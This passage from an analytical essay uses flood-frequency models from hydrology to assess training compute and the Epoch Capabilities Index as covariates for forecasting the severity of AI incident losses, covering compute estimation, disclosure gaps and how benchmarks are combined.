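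The preferred model included a physical covariate at 97% of gauges and used the date alone at 1%. Annual rainfall was the most common covariate. It affected the location parameter, which sets the general level of floods, at 65% of gauges, but the scale parameter at only 21%. Winter rainfall worked better in some parts of southern England. This makes physical sense because many rivers there flow over chalk, where floods depend on how far winter rain has raised the water table.

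These results are evidence that rainfall affects floods, as expected, but they are less helpful in explaining why floods change over the decades. At 36% of gauges, the best model included both the date and a physical covariate. Faulkner and colleagues replaced both with the physical covariate in its original form, including its trend. If trends in rainfall had caused the trends in floods, this simpler model should have performed better, but at most of these gauges it didn't. Rainfall could explain which years had large floods without explaining why floods were getting larger. Similarly, an AI index could explain why one incident was worse than another without explaining a rise in severity over time.

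Wasko, Jayaweera and colleagues (2025), in *Using global temperature as a covariate to project flood risk*, found a similar split for extreme rainfall. Precipitable water, the total moisture in the air, scored better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is similar to BIC but penalises extra parameters less at most sample sizes. But global temperature better reproduced how much extreme rainfall had changed over the historical period, for storms of different lengths and rarities. They used temperature for their projections.

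The choice of criterion mattered even more for coastal flooding. In *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels*, Wong, Torline and Zhang (2020) analysed records from 36 tide gauges on the US East and Gulf coasts, each with 18 to 105 years of usable data. They subtracted changes in average sea level, leaving mainly tides and storm surges. The candidate covariates were time, global temperature, global sea level and the North Atlantic Oscillation. For each covariate, they tried every combination of fixed and varying parameters in both a model of annual maximums and a threshold model like the one proposed here for AI losses.

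With no penalty for extra parameters, some non-stationary model scored best at every gauge, but with BIC, a stationary model scored best in both families. Temperature did best overall on a Bayesian score that penalises parameter values that look implausible given other gauges. For annual maximums, with AIC or no penalty, temperature was most often the best covariate at gauges with less than 55 years of data, while gauges with more were generally split between sea level and the North Atlantic Oscillation.

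Coastal floods may be nonstationary even where BIC favours a stationary model. With 50 observations, the penalty for each extra parameter is about 3.9 points under BIC and 2 under AIC, so adding a real but modest effect can improve a model's AIC score while worsening its BIC score. The differences in score were sometimes tiny. At the Chesapeake Bay Bridge Tunnel, the AIC scores of all the annual-maximum models lay between 549.79 and 550.42, a range that Wong and colleagues regard as almost no difference.

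The forecasts differed far more than the scores. For Boston, the estimated once-in-50-years storm tide in 2050 was about 3.1 metres, but the 13 models' estimates spanned 4.4 metres. Reporting only the best-scoring model would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

Models with a covariate had the best BIC at almost every English and Welsh river gauge but at none of the coastal ones. The choice of covariates probably explains a large part of this difference. Annual rainfall varies from year to year, differs between catchments and feeds the river directly, whereas time, global temperature and global sea level mostly rise and have the same values for every gauge. The frontier value of an AI index behaves much more like global temperature than like local rainfall.

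Wong and colleagues also found that when they let only one parameter of the threshold model vary, the most common choice was the rate of exceedances rather than their size. Letting the rate vary improved the Bayesian score at all 36 gauges, whichever covariate they used. Likewise, a change in the frequency of serious AI incidents may become visible well before a change in their severity.

Trying many covariates also raises the risk of choosing an irrelevant one. *Modeling nonstationary intensity-duration-frequency curves for urban areas of India under changing climate* fits 2,313 models to rainfall in 16 urban areas. If an analyst tested that many irrelevant covariates at the usual 5% level, about 116 would look significant by chance. After a search this large, an analyst needs a physical reason to believe the best-fitting model, or new data to test it on.

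### The reservoir index

Most of these covariates describe nature, but people also change floods deliberately. Spain had 58 large dams in 1900 and 1,195 in 2000. A reservoir can hold back part of a flood and release the water later, so López and Francés needed a covariate that represented protection. Their reservoir index is

RI = Σ (Aᵢ/A_T) × (Cᵢ/C_T)

Calculating it for a river gauge takes four steps:

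1. For each dam upstream, divide the area that drains into its reservoir (Aᵢ) by the whole area that drains to the gauge (A_T).
2. Divide the reservoir's capacity (Cᵢ) by the volume of water that flows past the gauge in an average year (C_T).
3. Multiply the two fractions.
4. Add up the results for all the dams.

If a reservoir collects water from 40% of the area and can hold half a year's flow, it contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the index. The same reservoir on a small tributary that drains 5% of the area would contribute 0.025, because most floodwater would not reach it. The index jumps when a new dam opens, so it can reproduce a sudden drop in floods that a smooth time trend would show as gradual.

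The reservoir index improved the model at six of the 12 gauges with dams upstream. Its latest value was above 0.25 at all six and below 0.13 at the other six. This pattern supports a causal interpretation better than a good fit at a single gauge could, because the effect is detectable only where there is a lot of storage.

A reservoir doesn't protect equally well against every storm. *Assessing the impacts of reservoirs on downstream flood frequency* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) covers three gauges on China's Han River, where large reservoirs opened in 1967 and 1992. At one gauge, the average annual flood fell by 72% between 1956–1966 and 1992–2013. At another, Huangzhuang, annual floods were mostly below 10,000 cubic metres per second after 1967, but the 1983 flood reached 25,600. The reservoir index can't explain that flood, because the dams were still there.

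Xiong and colleagues point to the timing and intensity of the rain. The 1983 flood came in October, near the end of the flood season. The operating rules let the largest reservoir's water level rise in stages as the season goes on, so there was probably too little empty space left. They therefore combined the reservoir index with rainfall:

composite index = P^(1/RI − 1)

The formula applies when RI is between 0 and 1. P is the probability that a rain event exceeds this one on at least one of several measures, such as intensity, volume or lateness in the year. P is high for ordinary rain and low for unusually heavy or late rain. A low composite index means the reservoirs gave little protection against that event.

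If RI is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the composite index equals P, which is 0.9 for ordinary rain and 0.435 for the rain of 1983. In the equation fitted at Huangzhuang, lowering the index from 0.9 to 0.435 raises the typical flood from about 5,700 to 11,000 cubic metres per second, with no change in the dams. If RI is 1, the exponent is zero and the composite index is 1 however hard it rains.

The composite index beat the original on the Schwarz criterion (BIC) at all three gauges and for all five distributions that Xiong and colleagues tried. Some of this advantage may be artificial, because they chose the rainfall measures that made the index correlate best with the floods they wanted to explain, and the criterion doesn't penalise that search. Heavy rain also causes larger floods on rivers without dams, so some of the improvement may have come from rainfall alone. A model with reservoirs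 and rainfall as two separate covariates could have shown how much.

An analyst could build a similar index for AI safeguards. If 40% of a company's agent actions go to human reviewers, and the reviewers have time to check half of those properly, review would contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the index. The Han River example is a reason not to treat this number as fixed. Reviewers have the least time when thousands of agents fail at once, so the safeguard could be weakest during the incidents that cause the largest losses.

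Leaving safeguards out would also change the meaning of b. If greater capability quadrupled σ while new safeguards halved it, then in a model with capability as its only covariate, b would reflect only the net doubling. That model would describe the past correctly but underestimate future losses if a company removed its safeguards or many users switched to an AI system without them.

### Applying these lessons to AI

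AI analysts can use some of these methods directly. They can hold back the most recent incidents as a test, as López and Francés did with recent floods, and report forecasts from several plausible models instead of one. They can also check whether an index has a larger effect where the cause it is supposed to measure is stronger. For example, if autonomy makes failures worse, an autonomy index should matter more for agents that can spend money than for chatbots that only answer questions.

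The rainfall data would be much harder to match for AI incidents. Lu and colleagues kept only stations with more than 30 years of records, whereas agents built on language models have been in wide use for only a few years. Even with those long records, estimates from single stations were noisy, so they pooled 181 stations, sharing information between nearby ones and using the same shape parameter ξ for all of them. Industries or types of harm could replace stations, with a shared ξ and separate values of σ, but nobody has established which of them are close enough to share information.

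Pooling has a limit, though, because all 181 stations share one history of carbon dioxide. More stations reduce the noise from individual storms, but they can't show that carbon dioxide caused the increase rather than something else that rose over the same period. Hydrologists rely on physics to show that. Scientists knew that warmer air holds more water before anyone fitted a rainfall model. AI incidents also share one history of frontier progress, unless the records identify the models involved, and no comparable law connects a benchmark score or a time horizon to the size of a loss.

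AI has one statistical advantage, which is that a capability index can grow tenfold in a few years, whereas carbon dioxide rose by only about 40% over the whole period of the Gulf Coast records. The same number of incidents gives a more precise estimate of b when the index varies more, so a short AI record may contain more information than one would expect from its length. But rapid growth also means that forecasts soon depend on index values far outside the range of the data. A straight line that fits systems with horizons of one to ten hours may not fit systems with horizons of a thousand hours.

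Unlike storms, people also respond to AI risk. After a large loss, companies may tighten permissions, insurers may exclude the activity, and criminals may switch to a different tool, and each response can change the relationship between the index and severity. Dams changed the relationship between rain and floods too, but hydrologists knew when each dam had opened and how much water it could hold. Analysts could account for AI safeguards in the same way only if developers disclosed similar details, including the dates of changes.

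## How well does training compute serve as the index?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the five candidate indices, training compute most resembles carbon dioxide in the rainfall models, because it is a physical quantity near the start of the causal chain and has the same unit everywhere.

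### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in pieces called tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the research institute's database of AI models, gives the usual shortcut. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so:

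training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones go into the formula.

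If a developer reveals its hardware but not the model's size, an analyst can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days on one type of chip. Each chip can do 125 trillion operations per second, so at 30% of top speed the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 30% is the least certain of these figures. In its recent cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes 15–35% for ordinary training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The same number of chip-hours could therefore represent amounts of reinforcement learning that differ by a factor of four.

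When a developer reveals neither, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

Some training compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI tells users to leave these out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark performance. The same advice applies to comparing training compute with benchmark scores as indices of severity. These estimates are benchmark scores in different units, so the two indices would agree whatever the incidents looked like.

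### Who discloses it, and what the gaps cost

Developers disclose the most about models whose parameters anyone can download. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Moonshot have published enough about some of theirs to allow a fairly good estimate of training compute. The leading closed developers publish much less. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but it rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

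Disclosure has since got worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, and Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that Epoch AI's database lists the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. A 2026 Epoch AI dataset of compute and capability scores has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are graded "speculative", which means that the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 either side of the estimate. The factor is 10 for figures graded "likely" and 3 for those graded "confident".

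Errors of this size would noticeably weaken the relationship a severity model finds between compute and losses. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the models' true compute has a standard deviation of 1 across a set of incidents, so that about two-thirds of the values are within a factor of ten of the median. If the true b is 0.3 and the errors are random, the fitted b will be about 0.28 with "confident" estimates, 0.22 with "likely" ones and 0.16 with "speculative" ones. With "speculative" estimates, ten times the compute would appear to raise σ, the scale of losses, by 45%, when it actually doubles σ.

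Dropping incidents that have no compute figure mainly removes those involving the newest closed models, which are among the most capable and most widely used. Using the frontier value partly avoids this problem because it needs only one figure for each date, but that figure is often speculative.

### The case for compute

Despite these gaps, compute has advantages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that it is the best available metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning how the model works. It is also hard to game, at least with a fixed training method, because cutting compute generally makes the model worse. Benchmarks and time horizons require tests on a finished model,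 and the number of users is unknown until after release.

Training compute is also defined for every kind of trained system. A voice cloner has no score on a coding benchmark, but the operations used to train it can still be counted. Many incidents involve images, voices and video, so this looks like a big advantage over indices made for language models.

Governments have already used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set reporting requirements at 10^26 operations, but it is no longer in force. Such rules help with measurement because companies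 have to calculate their models' training compute. A regulator may then hold a better figure than Epoch AI can estimate, though an insurer would still need access to it.

Sources agree less about which operations to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on specialised data). Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main training run, because the research relating compute to performance measured that run. Epoch AI adds later training but leaves out generating synthetic data. None of these totals covers a company's failed runs and experiments. A severity model can use any of these definitions, but it has to use the same one for every developer.

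### Capability that compute misses

Language models first go through pre-training, in which they learn to predict text. In a 2025 analysis written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. At that time, more compute meant a larger model trained on more data, and such a model was fairly reliably more capable. Several newer methods have weakened this relationship between training compute and capability.

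Training compute can miss large capability gains, and the clearest case is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with this extra training. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. In a severity model with b at 0.3, a 10% increase in compute raises σ by 3%, so the index would barely reflect the change if users trusted o1 with much larger jobs than they gave GPT-4o.

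OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. An analyst who measured capability by the training compute of the model involved in each incident would have to treat GPT-5 as less capable than GPT-4.5.

Distillation has a similar effect. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and usually only the student's compute counts. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing models can reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten. Enlarging a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch reduces it by 20–76%. They also describe how a company could train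 a teacher above the legal threshold, keep it unreleased, and sell only a student below the threshold. The same method would lower the company's premiums if its insurer set them by compute.

Synthetic data also shifts some of the compute behind a model's capability to another model. Generating training text for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's entire pre-training. Adding that to phi-4's total would still leave out the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, which made the generated text useful for training.

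A model can also use more compute at run time, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that run-time compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, but the cost per request rises by a factor of 100,000 or more. Few businesses would pay that for routine work. Still, one customer may run a model at its cheapest setting while another lets it reason for an hour and use software tools. An incident record would show the same training compute for both, even though their capabilities would probably be very different.

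### Effective compute

Together, these changes have increased capability per FLOP. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 with little more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4 scored 147 with about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, although its compute figure is one of the speculative ones. With b at 0.3, a severity model based on training compute would predict losses nearly four times as large from Grok 4 as from Kimi K2.5, even though their scores are almost the same.

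Researchers try to correct for this with effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is relative to a base year. If developers in 2026 need a tenth of the compute they needed in 2025 to reach the same capability, efficiency has risen tenfold, and 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

Nobody knows how fast efficiency is rising. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a 10-fold increase per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2- to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same capability at different dates and gets a median of about 10-fold, but individual comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper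 describes the method as quite unreliable.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least training compute needed to match a given capability level falls, which includes gains from copying the leaders. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds progress of only about 1.6 times a year. The broader measure is more relevant for incidents, because a capable model can cause the same loss whether its developer invented a better algorithm or bought better data.

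These rates matter because a severity model that uses physical compute attributes the effect of efficiency gains to physical compute. Suppose σ really depends on effective compute, with an exponent of 0.1. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at five times a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows fiftyfold, and σ rises by a factor of 50^0.1, or 1.48. An analyst who uses physical compute at the frontier would see σ rise by 48% while compute rises fivefold, and would estimate the exponent b as 0.24 rather than 0.1.

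| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of 10^25 FLOP in 2026, in 2023 FLOP | Fitted b when the true exponent is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10^25 | 0.14 |
| 5× | 1.25 × 10^27 | 0.20 |
| 10× | 10^28 | 0.24 |
| 50× | 1.25 × 10^30 | 0.34 |

An inflated b would distort forecasts only if the growth rates of compute and efficiency changed relative to each other. This could happen if cost or a shortage of power slowed compute growth. If compute only doubled each year from 2026 to 2029 while efficiency kept growing tenfold a year, the fitted model would forecast a 66% rise in σ over the three years, but the actual rise would be 146%. Refitting the model with the new data would then give a higher b, even though the relationship between capability and harm had not changed.

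The value of b also depends on how the analyst assigns compute to incidents. In this example, b would be 0.1 if the analyst compared large and small models from the same year, because both benefit from the same efficiency, and 0.24 if the analyst compared frontier models from different years. A data set with models of mixed ages would give a value in between, which would shift as old models dropped out of use. Adding the date as a second covariate would help in principle, but frontier compute follows the calendar so closely that their effects would be hard to separate.

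Heim and Koessler say effective compute is a better proxy for risk than training compute, but much harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate efficiency from benchmark scores, so an index based on effective compute would share the problem of a benchmark index. Many estimates also assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is untrue and would undermine comparisons between companies.

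Tiny and frontier models from the same year may need different efficiency multipliers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. In its experiments, replacing the older LSTM design with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the much larger gains the paper infers for real models are extrapolations.

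### From compute to harm

An insurer with a perfect measure of effective compute would know how capable a system is, but not what it has permission to do, who uses it or what safeguards surround it. An AI purchasing agent has the same training compute whether its spending limit is $1,000 or $10 million. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%, so someone could use it to remove a downloadable model's safeguards and leave the model's position on the index almost unchanged. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, some of which are presumably far more dangerous than others.

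Small models also cause serious harm. Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a two-hundredth of GPT-4's total. With b at 0.3, a severity model would put the scale of its losses at no more than about a fifth of GPT-4's, yet a criminal can commit a large fraud with a fake image. Having a compute figure for every type of system is therefore less useful than it first appears, because the same amount of compute doesn't give image and text models the same ability to do damage. An analyst would need at least a separate intercept a for each type of system.

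Heim and Koessler do offer a causal argument, which matches some of the earlier reasons to expect a positive b: a more capable model is more dangerous in the wrong hands, and people use it more widely and rely on it more heavily. This is plausible, but a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year, and nobody knows how much more capable. That makes it hard to forecast AI losses from training compute.

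### A filter is not a regression

Most of this wouldn't trouble Heim and Koessler, because they propose compute as an initial filter rather than a measure of risk. They call it "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. Regulators would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, and evaluations of those models would then determine which precautions each one needs.

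The argument for compute thresholds doesn't by itself justify using compute as the covariate in a severity model. A threshold used as a filter can work well with a crude proxy, because it only has to catch most of the dangerous models, and later evaluations will clear any harmless ones it catches. A regression has no second stage to correct such errors. It assumes that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies σ by the same amount, whether from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26, so every model in the wrong place on the scale affects the estimate of b.

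Replacing the FLOP figure with an indicator for models above 10^25 would not avoid the problem either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates that 103 to 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028. The indicator would therefore pick out the leading models in 2023 but include many ordinary ones by 2028.

Experts are split even on using training compute as a filter. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report a survey of 166 experts in autumn 2024, which used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute averaged only 0.28, and respondents were more divided on it than on any of the other 97 statements. They were more supportive of using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68), but people in the private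 sector leaned slightly against this (−0.17) while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Companies would bear the burden of the scrutiny, which may explain part of the gap. Respondents agreed much more broadly that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20).

The survey took place just as the first reasoning models were appearing, so opinion may have changed since, probably against compute. Its questions were also about regulation, where being able to measure an index before release is a major benefit. This matters little for a severity model, which an analyst fits after the incidents have happened.

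Compute is most useful for comparing models that share a developer, a date and a training method. Training compute in the Llama 3 family ranges from about 7 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of more than 50, and Meta used much the same techniques throughout. If enough severe incidents involved models of each size, an analyst could estimate b without efficiency gains distorting the estimate. This wouldn't work for Llama 4, because Meta distilled the smaller models from a larger one.

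## How well do combined benchmark scores serve as the index?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Training compute only roughly predicts what a model can do. Benchmarks test this directly, so scores reflect gains from better training methods, which compute doesn't measure. Outsiders can also test a closed model without knowing how its developer trained it.

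### The trouble with a single benchmark

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum. In March 2023, GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so GSM8K could hardly distinguish it from better models. GPT-4 scored only 1% on the much harder OTIS Mock AIME, but by August 2025 GPT-5 scored 91%. For incidents from 2023 to 2026, either benchmark would give nearly the same value to many models of very different ability.

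Using a percentage score as the index also caps the predicted scale of losses, σ, because no score can exceed 100%. Epoch AI's fitted curves imply that a model scoring 39% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, should score about 25% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A stronger model should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Suppose σ is $1 million for the weaker model and $2 million for the stronger one. If the index x is the WeirdML score, σ doubles with every 20 percentage points and cannot exceed $8.3 million. If x is the ARC-AGI score, σ cannot exceed $3 million. Both caps come from the tests and are unrelated to how much damage AI can do.

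### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by combining scores from 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's current version. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI value). D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This means ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better but saturates sooner.

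Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the score. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard one and scores 50%. Let the slope α be 0.1 for both benchmarks, and set A's capability at 130.

1. A's 90% puts it ln(9)/0.1 = 22 points above the easy benchmark, whose difficulty is therefore 108.
2. A's 20% puts it 14 points below the hard benchmark, whose difficulty is therefore 144.
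3. B's 50% means that its capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, so B is also at 144.
4. B should then score 97% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

A's two scores link the benchmarks, which lets us place B on the scale. But three scores aren't enough to determine the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, B would be at 137, and its lead over A would be half as large. Estimating slopes takes results from many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by minimising the squared errors. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which also gives each model a 90% interval.

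Scores near the ends of a benchmark's range carry little information. With a slope of 0.1, an increase from 50% to 54% corresponds to 1.6 points of capability, while an increase from 95% to 99% corresponds to 16.5. A few mistakes in the answer key could account for the second increase. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute, so any agreement between the ECI and training compute in the later comparison of indices is a finding rather than a product of the method. The exception is compute figures that Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores.

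### An arbitrary scale

The predicted scores depend only on α(C − D), so they don't change if 50 is added to every capability C and difficulty D, or if every C and D is doubled and every slope α is halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In the original units of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, these two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points. Switching to the original units would only make b about 24 times larger.

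When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If σ grows with the horizon to the power 0.3, as in earlier examples, b would be about 0.042 per ECI point, and σ would grow by a factor of 2.3 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An older Epoch AI table puts GPT-4o at 129 and o1 at about 141, a difference that would raise σ by more than 60%, compared with at most 3% under a compute index. The ECI also puts GPT-5 well above GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 ranks higher by compute.

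Replacing the ECI with a curved function of itself, however, changes the severity model. Suppose σ is $1 million at an ECI of 130 and $2 million at 150, and an insurer wants a forecast for 170. The three versions of x below all rank models in the same order and fit both known values exactly.

| Index x in log σ = a + b·x | σ at 130 | σ at 150 | Forecast at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ARC-AGI score | $1 million | $2 million | $2.6 million |
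| ECI | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Time horizon in hours, doubling every five points | $1 million | $2 million | $131 billion |

The last forecast is implausible, but the first two both look reasonable at a glance. The argument for using the ECI is that, in theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. However, Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of the intervals comes from modelling assumptions, so going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Data on losses could show which spacing works best for modelling severity, but only if there were many severe incidents spread along the whole scale.

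### Values that change after publication

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. Grok 4 scored 145.9 in the older table and 147 in the 2026 data set. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its score was 166 by 23 October. New benchmarks are a likely cause of such changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high, because few models had yet scored well on them.

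Revisions of one or two points are small next to the errors in compute estimates. Suppose ECI values have a standard deviation of 10 points across a set of incidents, and random errors have a standard deviation of two points. The fitted b would be about 4% too low, whereas "speculative" compute figures nearly halved it. A change of rules could do more harm than random errors, since it might move all recent models in the same direction or remove weak models that no longer have enough mid-range scores. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two anchor models.

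An analyst should therefore save a dated copy of the index, including the intervals, the list of benchmarks and the rules for including models. Refitting the severity model with a later copy would show whether the model's results depend on the version of the index. An analyst also needs old copies to test forecasts fairly on past data. For example, a test that forecasts 2026 losses from 2024 data but uses ECI values published in 2026 would benefit from results that nobody had in 2024.

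### Comparing models from different developers

Most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks. In the data for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. Random gaps would only widen the intervals, but developers choose which scores to publish, so the gaps can also bias the estimates. Suppose model B also scored 30% on a second hard benchmark with the same difficulty and slope, but its developer did not publish the score. B's place on the scale would be about four points too high.

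Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. Neither step helps if a developer has trained a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A severity model would then predict larger losses from an open-weight model than from a closed model of the same real ability.

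The same model can also have several scores. In Epoch AI's older table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 142.5 when it can reason at length before answering and 138.1 when it can't. With b at 0.042, this difference changes σ by about 20%. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score, since GPT-5 scored very slightly lower on its high reasoning setting than on its medium one.

Scoring every model at its best setting treats developers equally, but it describes the system the developer could offer rather than the one that failed. If a company processes refunds with the cheapest setting, the mistakes come from that setting. Taking the best score on each benchmark separately, as Epoch AI did in one analysis discussed below, can describe a combination that no customer has ever run. Model names also make it hard to identify the system that failed. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 differ by 3.5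 points in the older table, but a news report would call both "GPT-4".

The ECI covers closed models much better than compute does, but it still leaves out image generators and voice cloners. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low even if they are excellent in their own field, so an analyst shouldn't give these missing systems low scores. Doing so would make a successful voice-cloning fraud look like evidence that weak systems cause large losses.

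### Anthropic's version and the pace of progress

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, sometimes called the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so a score of 160 on Anthropic's version isn't equivalent to 160 on Epoch AI's, and an analyst can't use one version for Claude models and the other for everyone else's. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, also has a capability index, the MCI, which appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

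Anthropic's index is still useful for questions about the pace of progress, which an insurer has to answer before forecasting losses. In the data for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rose in a straight line by about 13 ECI points a year. Anthropic's index also followed a straight line until the company's Mythos Preview model of April 2026 came out well above it. The estimated increase in the pace of progress depends on where the analyst puts the bend in the line. In the figures quoted by *Over eight months of progress in two*, a bend at Claude Opus 4.5 raises growth from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. A bend at the next model, Opus 4.6, raises it from 15.7 to 67.4, but that higher rate is based on a gap of just two months between models. If b were 0.042 on this scale as well, σ at the frontier would grow about 3.3-fold a year with the bend at Opus 4.5 and more than 16-fold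 with the bend at Opus 4.6.

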